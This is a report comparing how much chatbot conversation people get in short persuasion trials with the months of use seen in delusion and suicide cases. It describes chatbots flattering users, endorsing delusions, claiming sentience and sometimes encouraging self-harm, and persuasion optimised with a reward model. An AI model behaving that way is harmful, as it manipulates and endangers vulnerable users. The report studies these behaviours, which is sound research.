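# Exposure dose in single-session persuasion experiments and in months-long chatbot conversations

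## What exposure dose means for a conversation

Exposure dose is the amount of conversation a person has had with a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that uses a large language model to answer typed messages. Most of what researchers know about how well chatbots change minds comes from small doses. In the usual experiment, a participant has one conversation lasting several minutes. The average in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was nine minutes. Since 2024, press reports, lawsuits and chat logs have described people who became deluded, harmed themselves or took their own lives after weeks or months of conversation. Some users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Whether results from the short experiments apply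 to months of conversation depends on how a chatbot's influence changes as a person talks to it more.

### How a persuasion trial works

The experiments are randomised trials, and most follow roughly the same steps. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant received one political issue at random and rated three statements about it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Straight afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

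The effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores at the end, in percentage points (pp). If the people who met the persuader finish at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 pp. The comparison is fair because random assignment, in a large sample, spreads stubborn people, well-informed people and people who like chatbots about evenly across both groups. The control group accounts for anything else that might shift an answer, such as thinking about the issue a second time. Adjusting for each person's opinion score from before the conversation makes the estimate more precise.

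Trials differ in their control groups and outcome scales. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so the comparison left out any effect of merely chatting. The seven studies compared in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) used five-point agreement scales, a 101-point scale and counts of who complied. A one-point change on an opinion scale does not measure the same thing as a one-point change in the share of people who comply.

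The method has two limits that matter for long use. First, it measures an average effect. An effect of 8 pp could mean that everybody moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move. Second, although researchers randomly assign who talks to the persuader, participants in many trials choose how long to continue. Hackenburg and Tappin's participants could stop after two turns or continue to ten, and those who stayed for ten may have been more open to the argument from the start. Some researchers avoid this problem by fixing the length. The standard conversations in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) ran for four turns, with a cap of ten minutes.

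### What a crisis case is as evidence

A crisis case is a documented or alleged instance of delusion, self-harm, suicide or violence linked to the person's chatbot use. The evidence varies widely in quality.

Chat logs are the most detailed source because they preserve the wording and the order of events. Moore and colleagues obtained logs from 19 users, partly through a survey that asked for volunteers and partly through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who report emotional harm from AI. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed events described in the logs. But logs are often missing part of a user's history, and the researchers had no official diagnoses.

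Court complaints are less direct evidence. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, alleging harms that included delusion and suicide. A complaint gives the plaintiff's account, with passages chosen by the plaintiff's lawyers, and no court has yet tested it. Reporters can interview relatives and check dates, but they have reason to pick the most striking stories. Surveys of personal accounts cover more people in less detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, of which 86 gave a month and year for the onset of harm. Without that date, nobody can tell which parts of the conversation came before the harm.

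None of these sources has a control group. Moore and colleagues kept only logs with signs of delusion, which suits their purpose of describing what happens in such conversations but means their data can't be used to estimate risk. To learn how dangerous 10,000 messages are, a researcher would also need to count the people who exchanged that many and came to no harm. Researchers also can't tell from a log whether its user would have fallen ill anyway. The cases do record conversations of a length, and in circumstances, that no ethics committee would let an experimenter impose.

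### Why a conversation has no single dose

A doctor can state a dose of medicine in milligrams, but outside medicine researchers use the word more loosely. In *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions*, Rowbotham, Conte and Hawe (2019) reviewed 130 studies of health programmes and found that "dose" could mean the number of classes people attended, the amount of material staff delivered, how much participants engaged with it, and sometimes the quality of the delivery.

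Speech therapists have had to define dose more exactly. *Defining the Level of Need and Total Intervention Time* (Tarvainen, Ståhlberg-Forsén and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who has one 45-minute session a week for ten weeks, with 90 teaching episodes in each session. The child's total dose can be correctly given as 900 episodes or as seven and a half hours, but converting between the two requires knowing the number of episodes per minute.

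The closest equivalent of a teaching episode in a conversation is a turn, which is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Ten turns are therefore twenty messages. Counting turns in real logs takes some judgement because ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which branches when a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation, so their count leaves out replies that a user may have read and then discarded.

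Conversations with the same number of turns can differ widely in word count. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots averaged 294 words a reply and the champion debaters who competed with them averaged 54, which over six turns comes to roughly 1,760 words against 320. Word count measures only what evaluators of health programmes call the dose delivered, while the dose received depends on how much of the text the user reads.

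Minutes are an imprecise measure of exposure because they include typing, waiting and looking away. The debaters needed about a minute and a half to write each reply, during which the other person had nothing to read. In *Beyond Usage Time*, a paper on therapy apps, Meyer, Betz and colleagues (2026) compare time in an app to time spent holding a pill, which is easy to log but only indirectly related to whatever produces the effect. Most of them work for a company that makes such apps and would benefit from the argument that short use can help patients, but the distinction between time and active exposure still holds.

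A session is one sitting, with a break before the next. It differs from a "conversation" in a chatbot's menu, since a user can return to one thread for weeks or open five in an evening. Five of Moore and colleagues' nineteen logs consist of a single thread without message times, so nobody can tell how many sessions they contain. Spacing is the length of the breaks, and span is the calendar time from the first session to the last. For example, participants in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) had four sessions of ten turns at one-week intervals, which makes 40 turns, 80 messages and a span of three weeks.

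Two hypothetical users illustrate why the distinctions matter. Anna talks to a chatbot through one night, while Ben has a ten-turn conversation with the same chatbot every Sunday for ten weeks.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 100 |
| Chatbot's words, at 150 a reply | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Minutes, at 3 a turn | 300 | 300 |
| Sessions | 1 | 10 |
| Break between sessions | none | one week |
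| Span | one night | nine weeks |

A common formula for cumulative dosage multiplies session length by frequency by programme duration, which gives 300 minutes for both Anna and Ben. But Anna has gone without sleep and has heard from no one else since the evening. Ben has had nine weeks in which to forget things, look things up, mention the chatbot to a sceptical friend and form a habit. Research has found that people learn verbal material better when they spread out their practice, which is another reason to record the schedule. *Describing what the body plays*, a checklist for reports on body-percussion lessons, includes the spacing of sessions for this reason, alongside their number, length and frequency. Total minutes cannot show whether spacing strengthens a chatbot's influence in the same way, so that needs to be tested by experiment.

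The chatbot's side of the exchange also changes. Its context window, the limited amount of text the language model can process when it generates a reply, normally includes earlier turns of the same conversation. A memory feature can also save details or passages from past chats and feed them into new ones. The hundredth session may therefore start from the user's name, worries and favourite theory, whereas every tablet in a bottle has the same contents. Users can also carry text between sessions themselves. One person in Moore and colleagues' logs pasted the same text into conversation after conversation to bring back a particular persona.

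The word "dose" can also cause confusion because one study uses it for something other than the amount of conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity in graded steps to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They call the size of the adjustment the "dose" and use "exposure" for repeated conversation. Some of their participants talked with the model every weekday for four weeks, and others only once. In this report, dose always means the amount of conversation, and intensity means how strongly a chatbot shows a trait such as warmth. The two can vary independently, so a person can have a large dose of a cold chatbot.

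### What the shape of the curve would imply

A dose-response curve relates the amount of exposure to the size of the effect. Rowbotham and colleagues warn that people who talk about dose tend to assume the effect always increases linearly with exposure. A single-session trial cannot test that assumption because it measures the effect at only two points, no conversation and about ten minutes of conversation, and many different curves fit two points.

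Suppose seven turns move opinion by 8 percentage points. If the effect grew linearly, 70 turns would move it by 80 points and 700 turns by 800, but the scale stops at 100. The effect on opinion must therefore stop growing linearly at some point. Linear growth could continue for longer with an outcome that has a wider range, such as the money a person spends on an imaginary invention.

A flattening curve rises quickly and then levels off. One formula that fits the same starting point is

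effect = 10 × turns ÷ (turns + 1.75),

which gives 8 points after seven turns, 9.8 after 70 and just under 10 after 700. Meyer and colleagues describe this sort of plateau in psychotherapy, where patients tend to improve most in the early sessions. If persuasion by chatbot follows it, a ten-minute trial has already caught most of the effect. The harm in the crisis cases would then need another explanation, perhaps that the people concerned respond quite unlike the average participant.

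The curve might also rise and then fall, as a user grows bored or suspicious. *Active Ingredients in Digital Cognitive Interventions* raises a similar possibility for brain-training programs, where both too little and too much practice may give poorer results. A short trial would then overstate the effect of months of use. A researcher who compared only a very short dose with a very long one might find the same small effect for both and miss a large one in between.

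With a threshold, nothing happens until exposure passes a certain amount. This shape would make short trials least useful, because six months of conversation could do serious damage even if ten minutes left every participant free of delusion. It is also the easiest shape to abuse in argument, since anyone can dismiss a null result by saying the dose was too small. Toxicologists have long argued over thresholds. *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses* explains that dose-response data alone can hardly ever establish a threshold, because a small sample or noisy measurements can hide a real effect at low doses.

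Group averages can hide sudden changes in individuals. If ten people each develop a false belief suddenly, one after 100 turns, the next after 200, and so on up to 1,000, the number affected rises steadily even though no one changed gradually. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, on the health risks of pollutants, makes the same point about populations, whose smooth curves can conceal a different threshold for each individual. Trials can also miss rare outcomes. If a conversation of a given length caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial that gave 1,000 people that dose would have about a 90% chance of observing no crises.

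A dose-response curve from one setting also may not apply in another. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill counted a dose-response relation as a sign that an exposure causes an effect, but *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* points out that most such curves are not straight and that their shape can change with the population and the outcome. Persuasion trials mostly measure paid volunteers' opinions on public policy. In crisis cases, the outcome is a delusion, an injury or a death, often in someone who was talking about their own life or about whether the chatbot is conscious. Longer trials on tax policy would show how more conversation affects opinions on tax policy, but separate evidence would be needed to show that it leads to delusion.

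## How long persuasion trials last and whether longer conversations persuade more

In the largest trials of AI persuasion, the typical conversation lasted six or seven turns, or 9 to 14 minutes. On average, it moved opinion by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points compared with a control group. Researchers have measured this immediate effect well, but they know much less about what a longer conversation would add, because participants in most trials chose when to stop.

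### The dose in the largest trials

The largest dataset comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025 and published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments had 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 when people who took part more than once are counted each time. They covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation the model received one of eight sets of instructions on how to persuade, such as telling stories or citing evidence. Participants earned a fixed fee after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven of the ten allowed. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and included about seven messages from the chatbot and six from the participant.

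These conversations moved opinion by 9.4 pp on average. People who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved further, by 15.2 pp, partly because they had more room to move. The smallest model, a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, shifted opinion by 1.2 pp, while a March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted it by nearly 12 pp. When the researchers selected the most effective combinations of model, instructions and training, the effect rose to 15.9 pp, still within ten turns.

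In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported four further experiments, in which AI competed with human persuaders under the same limits of two and ten turns. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade had 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments that measured opinions on ten UK policy issues, the median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 pp compared with a neutral chat, ordinary online workers by 4.7 pp, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3 pp. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

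In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation that lasted a median of five turns and ten minutes. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. All these effects were measured in the minutes after the conversation, and follow-up surveys found much smaller effects.

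Many people in the three opinion experiments took part more than once. The pooled analysis covers 16,088 conversations by 4,055 people, or about four each, so a regular participant may have spent nearly an hour talking to persuaders. But within each experiment, every session dealt with a different issue, so we can't tell from these sessions how a second or third conversation would affect the same belief. The researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

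Trials that describe their conversations as sustained are not much longer. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people took part in an experiment on spoken conversation with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Conversations were limited to 12 minutes and averaged 10.4 minutes, with about 16 turns and 1,310 words. That is more than twice as many turns as in the written trials in about the same time, because people speak in short bursts and the researchers kept the chatbot's replies brief.

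Many studies provide even less exposure than this. Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases up to May 2025 for experiments that compared persuasion by language models with persuasion by people. Out of 112 records, seven studies met their criteria and yielded 12 estimates. Seven estimates came from single messages of under 500 words, and the other five came from dialogues in only three studies. The researchers grouped written messages by length but put all dialogues in one category regardless of length, and they had no category for repeated sessions.

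Their meta-analysis compared language models with human persuaders and found no significant difference in the results between one-off messages and dialogues. This result is weak evidence on whether conversation persuades more, because if conversation made both models and humans more persuasive by the same amount, the difference between them would stay the same. The review also excluded trials without human persuaders, which rules out experiments like those in *Science*.

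### What a conversation adds to a single message

The most direct randomised evidence that more exposure persuades more comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They assigned some participants to read one 200-word persuasive message and others to have a conversation with the same model. With GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by 6.1 pp and the conversation moved it 2.94 pp more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 pp and the conversation moved it 3.60 pp more.

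A message that takes a minute to read therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. GPT-4o sent an average of nine messages per conversation and GPT-4.5 sent seven. If the opening message were as effective as the 200-word text, each later message would have added only about 0.4 to 0.6 pp on average. Real conversations don't follow this pattern exactly, since a chatbot may open with a question and make its best argument later. Still, the results are consistent with later messages adding less than earlier ones.

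However, people in the conversation group saw more text and spent more time on the issue than those who read a fixed text. They could also raise the objection that mattered most to them and get an answer. Any of these differences could explain the extra 3 pp. Separating them would require a third group that read a text as long as a whole conversation, which the experiments did not include.

### Counting claims instead of turns

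The same researchers looked for an explanation in the content of the conversations. They used GPT-4o to identify fact-checkable claims, such as statistics or historical events, and found 466,769. To test the model's counts, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated strongly with the model's (0.87).

Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 pp increase in persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). To estimate this, Hackenburg and colleagues grouped the conversations by the instructions the chatbot had received, then compared each group's average number of claims with its average opinion at the end. The instructions were assigned at random, so this was a randomised comparison, unlike one between individuals who happened to hear many claims and individuals who heard few.

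The results of the third experiment show, however, that the instructions changed not only the number of claims. The table gives the average number of messages participants sent and claims the chatbot made, and the effect relative to a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Participant's messages | Claims | Effect relative to basic (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
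| Give facts and evidence | 5.4 | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Choose freely among all strategies | 6.0 | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 4.9 | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | 5.8 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 5.6 | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 5.7 | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 6.0 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Listen first, then argue | 6.7 | 2.4 | −3.5 |

The chatbots told to listen first, a technique known as deep canvassing, had the longest conversations but persuaded least, while those told to give facts persuaded most in fairly short conversations. The number of claims is also an imperfect predictor of persuasion. Chatbots that stressed how many other people agreed made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as those given the basic instruction, but persuaded slightly less. A statistic about how many people support a policy may be less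 convincing than one about what the policy does.

Two other randomised comparisons in the 2025 data separate the length of a conversation from its effect. One compares models of different sizes. In the first experiment, people sent an average of 6.5 messages to the smallest Qwen model and 6.7 to Llama-3.1-405B, which has roughly 800 times as many parameters. The smaller model moved opinion by 1.2 pp and the larger one by 8.7 pp.

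In the other comparison, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With a small Llama model, this raised the effect from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, while the number of messages from participants fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

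These data rule out using the number of turns as a proxy for the amount of persuasion, but they don't prove that extra turns are useless. A chatbot that listens first differs in many ways from one that recites evidence, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of extra turns.

### A test that held the number of turns steady

The second of the 2026 experiments came closer to isolating the effect of the amount of information. Hackenburg and colleagues had noticed that the AI wrote far more than the debaters and answered almost instantly, so they created a version that had to match the debaters' typical message length and writing time.

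The delay was easy to impose, but language models follow instructions about word count only loosely. The researchers solved this by adjusting the instruction every day. If p is the share of the conversations already completed and M is the model's average message length so far, the next day's target was

target = (51 − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

where 51 words was the length they were aiming for. Suppose half of the conversations are complete and the model has averaged 60 words. The target for the other half becomes 42, which would bring the overall average back to 51. In practice the slowed-down AI averaged 55 words a message and waited 92 seconds before replying.

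The experiment compared it with the unrestricted AI and with 43 debaters who had just received about eight hours of coaching in arguing like the AI.

| | Unrestricted AI | Slowed-down AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before a reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Effect relative to unrestricted AI (pp) | 0 | −4.2 | −4.1 |

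Conversations with the two versions of the AI had the same number of turns, but the slowed-down version was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive. It produced about 350 words per conversation, compared with 1,900 for the other version, and about 12 checkable claims, compared with 37. Participants must have spent close to ten minutes waiting for the slowed-down AI to answer, and that time did not make up for the missing text.

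The coached debaters had nearly two fewer turns than the slowed-down AI but were just as persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp. Persuasive effects also differed between groups with equal numbers of turns.

The experiment could not show whether the number of turns matters, because both versions of the AI had the same number. The slowed-down AI would have needed 35 turns to deliver as many words as the unrestricted AI did in 6.5, and nobody knows whether it would then have persuaded people as much.

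The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of the AI after the conversation. On a 100-point scale, the slowed-down AI scored about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much people felt they had learned, and 6 or 7 points lower on how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat. The larger drops on the two informational ratings support the researchers' view that information explains most of the gap, but a duller conversation may have contributed. The test changed message length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

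### How quickly additional information loses its effect

The 2026 data also suggest that each new claim adds less than the one before. The restriction removed about 25 claims and reduced persuasion by 4.2 pp, or 0.17 pp per claim. The 2025 estimate was 0.30 pp per claim, from conversations with far fewer claims. The models and issues differed between the two sets of experiments, so the rates are only roughly comparable. But in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step, and a straight line fitted the 13 conditions well.

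If persuasion rises logarithmically with the number of claims, the throughput test implies a gain of about 2.6 pp per doubling, since going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. At that rate, another 10 pp would take almost four more doublings, or more than 500 claims in total, as many as the unrestricted AI made in 14 conversations. This calculation extends the curve far beyond the data and assumes that only the number of claims matters. Still, it shows that influence could keep growing over a very long conversation while each ten-minute stretch added almost nothing that a trial could detect.

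There is also reason to doubt that the number of claims explains everything. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive, though the logarithmic curve would put it 3 or 4 pp ahead. Perhaps the debaters chose their few claims well, or perhaps people found the slowed-down AI's short messages less convincing for other reasons.

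The researchers offer three possible explanations for why claims persuade, and these lead to different expectations about long use:

- Each claim may add a little weight of its own. In that case, influence could keep building for as long as the chatbot has something new to say.
- More claims may raise the chance that a person hears the one argument that works on them. Once they have heard it, further conversation would add little.
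- People may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. The impression could then be complete within a few minutes.

The experiments can't distinguish between these. In all three, the supply of fresh arguments matters. On a public policy question, a chatbot may run out of relevant facts within an hour or so, after which a longer conversation would be mostly repetition.

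### What happens to belief from one turn to the next

Measuring opinion only before and after a conversation doesn't show when it changed. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington asked participants to rate their agreement after every message from GPT-5, which always argued against their initial position. The researchers then used a clustering method to sort 84 participants into two groups by how their ratings changed during the conversation.

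Forty-four people barely changed their views, with an average change of 0.04 by the end. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then moved partly back and settled. Their average change by the end was 0.44, or 44 points if the figure is a share of the 100-point scale. The later turns did not add to the early change for this group, so a trial that had stopped sooner might have recorded a bigger effect.

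This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the sample was small. Most of the conversations also ended after four turns, so the drift back could have continued, stopped or reversed in longer ones. Clustering methods divide people into groups even when their responses vary smoothly. Asking people for a rating after every message may also change how they respond, for instance by reminding them where they started.

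Some turns matter much more than others. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) assigned 480 people in Japan to a five-turn conversation in which a chatbot encouraged healthier eating. In some conditions, a second chatbot joined as a fellow listener. It expressed scepticism at first, then said in the third turn that it had been persuaded. Participants' acceptance rose at that point.

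The experiment also came close to randomly assigning some participants to a longer conversation. These participants first had five turns of small talk with the second chatbot, which doubled their total to ten. When that chatbot later accepted the argument, attitudes changed most among the people who had chatted with it beforehand. But attitude change was suppressed among participants who had the same small talk with a chatbot that did not accept the argument. The extra conversation seems to have made people care more about the second chatbot's position.

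A longer conversation can also weaken the chatbot's case, because the chatbot may change its own position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial topics. One group read a fixed statement written by a language model, and the others debated with a chatbot that had taken a position. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially toward the user's.

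When the chatbot had information about a participant's background and views, both the participant and the chatbot shifted their stances more than in debates with the standard chatbot, though the participants' shift was still small. Both were most likely to change stance when the participant told a personal story.

The chatbots had different tasks, which may explain why this result differs from the effects of 9 to 14 pp. In the Hackenburg trials, the model had instructions to persuade the person to adopt a fixed position. The chatbots that Jiang and colleagues studied moved towards the user's position as the debate went on. Once a chatbot has adopted the user's view, further turns expose the user to agreement instead of the opposing argument. The Jiang study was also far smaller, with an average of fewer than 90 people per condition, so it could have missed a modest shift in opinion.

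The spoken conversations about feminism lie between these two designs. Frantzi and colleagues told the chatbot to hold its position where it could, but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. Opinions moved toward the assigned position, and more so when the chatbot argued that feminism had not gone far enough. The chatbots flattered and accommodated people in nearly every conversation, but this was associated with how people felt about the experience, not with how far their opinions moved. In a single conversation, at least, the position the chatbot argued for, rather than its flattery, seems to have persuaded people. A ten-minute trial would not detect an effect of flattery that depends on people liking the chatbot enough to come back.

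### Why longer conversations in the data cannot answer the question

The Hackenburg trials contain tens of thousands of conversations of two to ten turns. Participants chose when to stop, so comparing long conversations with short ones to see which changed more minds could give a badly wrong result.

Suppose a chatbot has its whole effect in the first two turns. Half of the participants are curious about the issue, move by 12 points and stay for ten turns. The other half are bored, move by 2 points and leave after two turns. A researcher who sorts these conversations by length will find a 10-point difference and may wrongly conclude that the eight extra turns caused it.

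The error can also go in the opposite direction. People who agree quickly may leave because they have nothing left to discuss, while stubborn people stay to argue. Longer conversations would then look less persuasive even if every turn helped. Both kinds of people probably took part, so nobody can say in advance whether the raw comparison overstates or understates the effect of longer conversations.

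The control group doesn't solve this problem, because people who stayed for ten turns of political argument may differ from those who stayed for ten turns of chat about pets. Adjusting for age, politics and initial opinion would help only if those things explained why people stayed. Tiredness, curiosity and liking the chatbot may also affect who stays, and they are harder to measure.

Figures from the first of the 2025 experiments suggest that the length of a conversation depends more on the participant and the setting than on the argument. People who discussed a political issue with a chatbot sent an average of 6.9 messages, compared with 6.8 in the control group, whose topics included cats, dogs and types of phone. This suggests that participants would have talked for about as long on almost any subject, though Hackenburg and colleagues take the average of seven turns as a sign that discussing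 politics with AI engaged people.

The same caution applies to the researchers' remark that long, information-dense conversations change political attitudes most effectively. Their randomised instructions provide good evidence about information density, but the evidence about length comes mainly from the comparison with a 200-word message, which doesn't show that ten turns persuade more than five.

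Settling whether longer conversations persuade more would require a trial that randomly assigns their length. A search of preprints found no such trial of persuasive conversations with a chatbot, with length set in either turns or minutes, but the search was not exhaustive and one may exist. Studies that fix the length of the conversation, such as the one that recorded belief after every message, mostly give everyone the same number of turns, so there are no groups with different conversation lengths to compare.

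Such a trial would be simple to design. Researchers could assign people to stop after two, five, ten or twenty turns, and pay them enough that few would leave early. They would analyse everyone by assigned length, including those who dropped out, because excluding dropouts would reintroduce self-selection. They would also have to decide whether the chatbot keeps introducing new claims in the additional turns, which would measure the effect of more information, or spreads the same claims over more turns, which would measure the effect of more time and contact.

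The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared two models in 2025 with about 2,650 people per model, the standard error of the difference was 0.44 pp. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.2 pp. If persuasion is already levelling off by the fifth turn, five more turns could easily add less than that, and a trial with a few hundred people in each group would probably miss the gain.

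## How much conversation the crisis cases involved

In most of the crisis cases with usable records, the person exchanged hundreds or thousands of times as many messages with a chatbot as a trial participant does, but most of their conversations were short. In the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed in their March 2026 paper, the median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, the same as the average number of turns in the 2025 persuasion trials. The difference in dose comes from the number of conversations and a minority of extremely long ones.

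The counts from logs cover everything in the files that users handed over, whereas the lawyers' complaints tend to quote the busiest days.

### The dose in 19 users' logs

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. That is an average of about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per user, and 82 messages per conversation.

Halving the number of messages gives slightly too many turns, because the chatbots sent more messages than the users did. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, classified messages from the same logs, and their counts add up to about 181,000 from users and 210,000 from chatbots. The average user therefore had about 9,500 turns, nearly 1,400 times as many as a participant in a seven-turn trial.

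A few people raise the average a lot. One user exchanged 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the two heaviest users account for almost half. The median user exchanged 12,062 messages, or roughly 5,600 turns. The five smallest logs are each a single conversation of 125 to 1,302 messages. Since logs are often incomplete, these people may have talked to chatbots much more than the logs show.

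Conversation lengths are just as uneven. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so together they can contain at most about 33,300 messages, less than 9% of the total. Many conversations in these logs were no longer than one in a trial, but almost all of the messages came from longer conversations.

Fourteen users submitted more than one conversation, and each had at least one with more than 560 messages, about 40 times the median. Nine had a conversation of more than 1,000 messages, and the longest reached 5,067. Two users routinely had long conversations, with medians of 106 and 196 messages. The others had medians between 6 and 33.

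For 12 of the 14 users, the longest conversation came in the first half of their conversations, and for four it came within the first 6%. This suggests that use did not simply build up to one very long final exchange. The researchers measured position by counting conversations, not days, so the result doesn't show how much calendar time followed the longest one.

Eleven of the logs have message times. They span 346 to 1,006 days, with a median of 583, and their users averaged between 6 and 208 messages a day. The harmful part of a 583-day log may have lasted only weeks, because the log begins with its first message, which may have had nothing to do with the later delusion. One person started by asking for career advice, and another became attached to the chatbot while writing a screenplay with it.

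The researchers did not report hours of use. At the pace of the Hackenburg trials, 1.3 to 2.3 minutes a turn, 9,500 turns would take 200 to 370 hours. This estimate is rough at best, because people may read and type at a different speed when nobody is paying them to finish.

### What the messages contained

To describe what people were exposed to, beyond the number of messages, Moore and colleagues read samples of all the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as expressing a delusional belief or claiming to be sentient. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each relevant code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A message counted as a match if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

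For the average user, 65% of the chatbot's messages contained praise, encouragement or reassurance, and 37.5% attached historic or cosmic importance to the user or their ideas. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages. About 15.5% of the user's messages showed delusional thinking.

Most of what users wrote was therefore not delusional, and the total dose overstates how much time they spent on false beliefs. But the model still marked 59,822 chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion, an average of more than 3,000 per user. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, about the error rate in a small check by human readers, the average user would still have received well over 2,000 such messages.

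Messages about suicide or violence were much rarer. The researchers checked every message the model had marked and confirmed 69 in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, about one in every 2,600 user messages. They confirmed another 82 about violence towards others. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

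### What came before the longest stretches of conversation

Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain kinds of message tend to come before a long stretch of further conversation. For each code they fitted a regression of this form:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × code present + b₂ × share of conversation completed + error

"Code present" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 otherwise. The third term is needed because a message near the start of a conversation has more messages after it than one near the end. Since the outcome is a logarithm, e^b₁ is a ratio. For example, a b₁ of 0.7 means that about twice as many messages follow when the code is present as when it is absent at the same relative point in the conversation.

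Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, were typically followed by more than twice as many messages as others at the same point in a conversation. Conversations also tended to continue longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient and after messages that attached grand significance to the user's ideas.

These are correlations. A chatbot's declaration of love may persuade someone to keep talking, but someone who already feels attached may both invite the declaration and stay longer. Romantic role-play may also run longer than a request for a recipe, whatever the chatbot says in any one message.

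The regression is particularly susceptible to bias from differences between users because it has no term for who the user was. Moore and colleagues accounted for the similarity of messages from the same person when they calculated the margins of error, but that does not remove the effect of different habits. If one person tends to have long, romantic conversations and another has short, practical ones, romance will predict length even if it doesn't affect how long either person's conversations last.

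The counts suggest that something like this happened. Romantic messages make up about 21% of all chatbot messages in the pooled logs but only 9% for the average user, so they must be more common in the biggest logs. Each message is also a separate data point, so a conversation with 1,000 messages carries far more weight in the analysis than one with 14. Comparing romantic and non-romantic conversations by the same person would be more convincing.

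The automated coding adds some uncertainty too. Three of the researchers labelled each of 560 test messages, and the model's labels matched the majority's 78% of the time. Most of the model's errors were false positives. The human majority confirmed 183 (61%) of the 299 messages the model marked as matches.

The model's accuracy varied widely between codes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored about 0.9 for both romantic interest from the chatbot and claims of sentience. It scored 0.24 for grand significance and 0.03 for friendly affection from the chatbot. The findings about romance and sentience are therefore more reliable than the one about grand significance, although the researchers tested each code on only 20 messages.

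The logs come from only 19 users, with no comparison group, so they can't show whether romantic messages also precede longer conversations among users who are well. Where the logs identify the model, 81% of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the figures may not apply to newer chatbots.

### How use grew before the crisis

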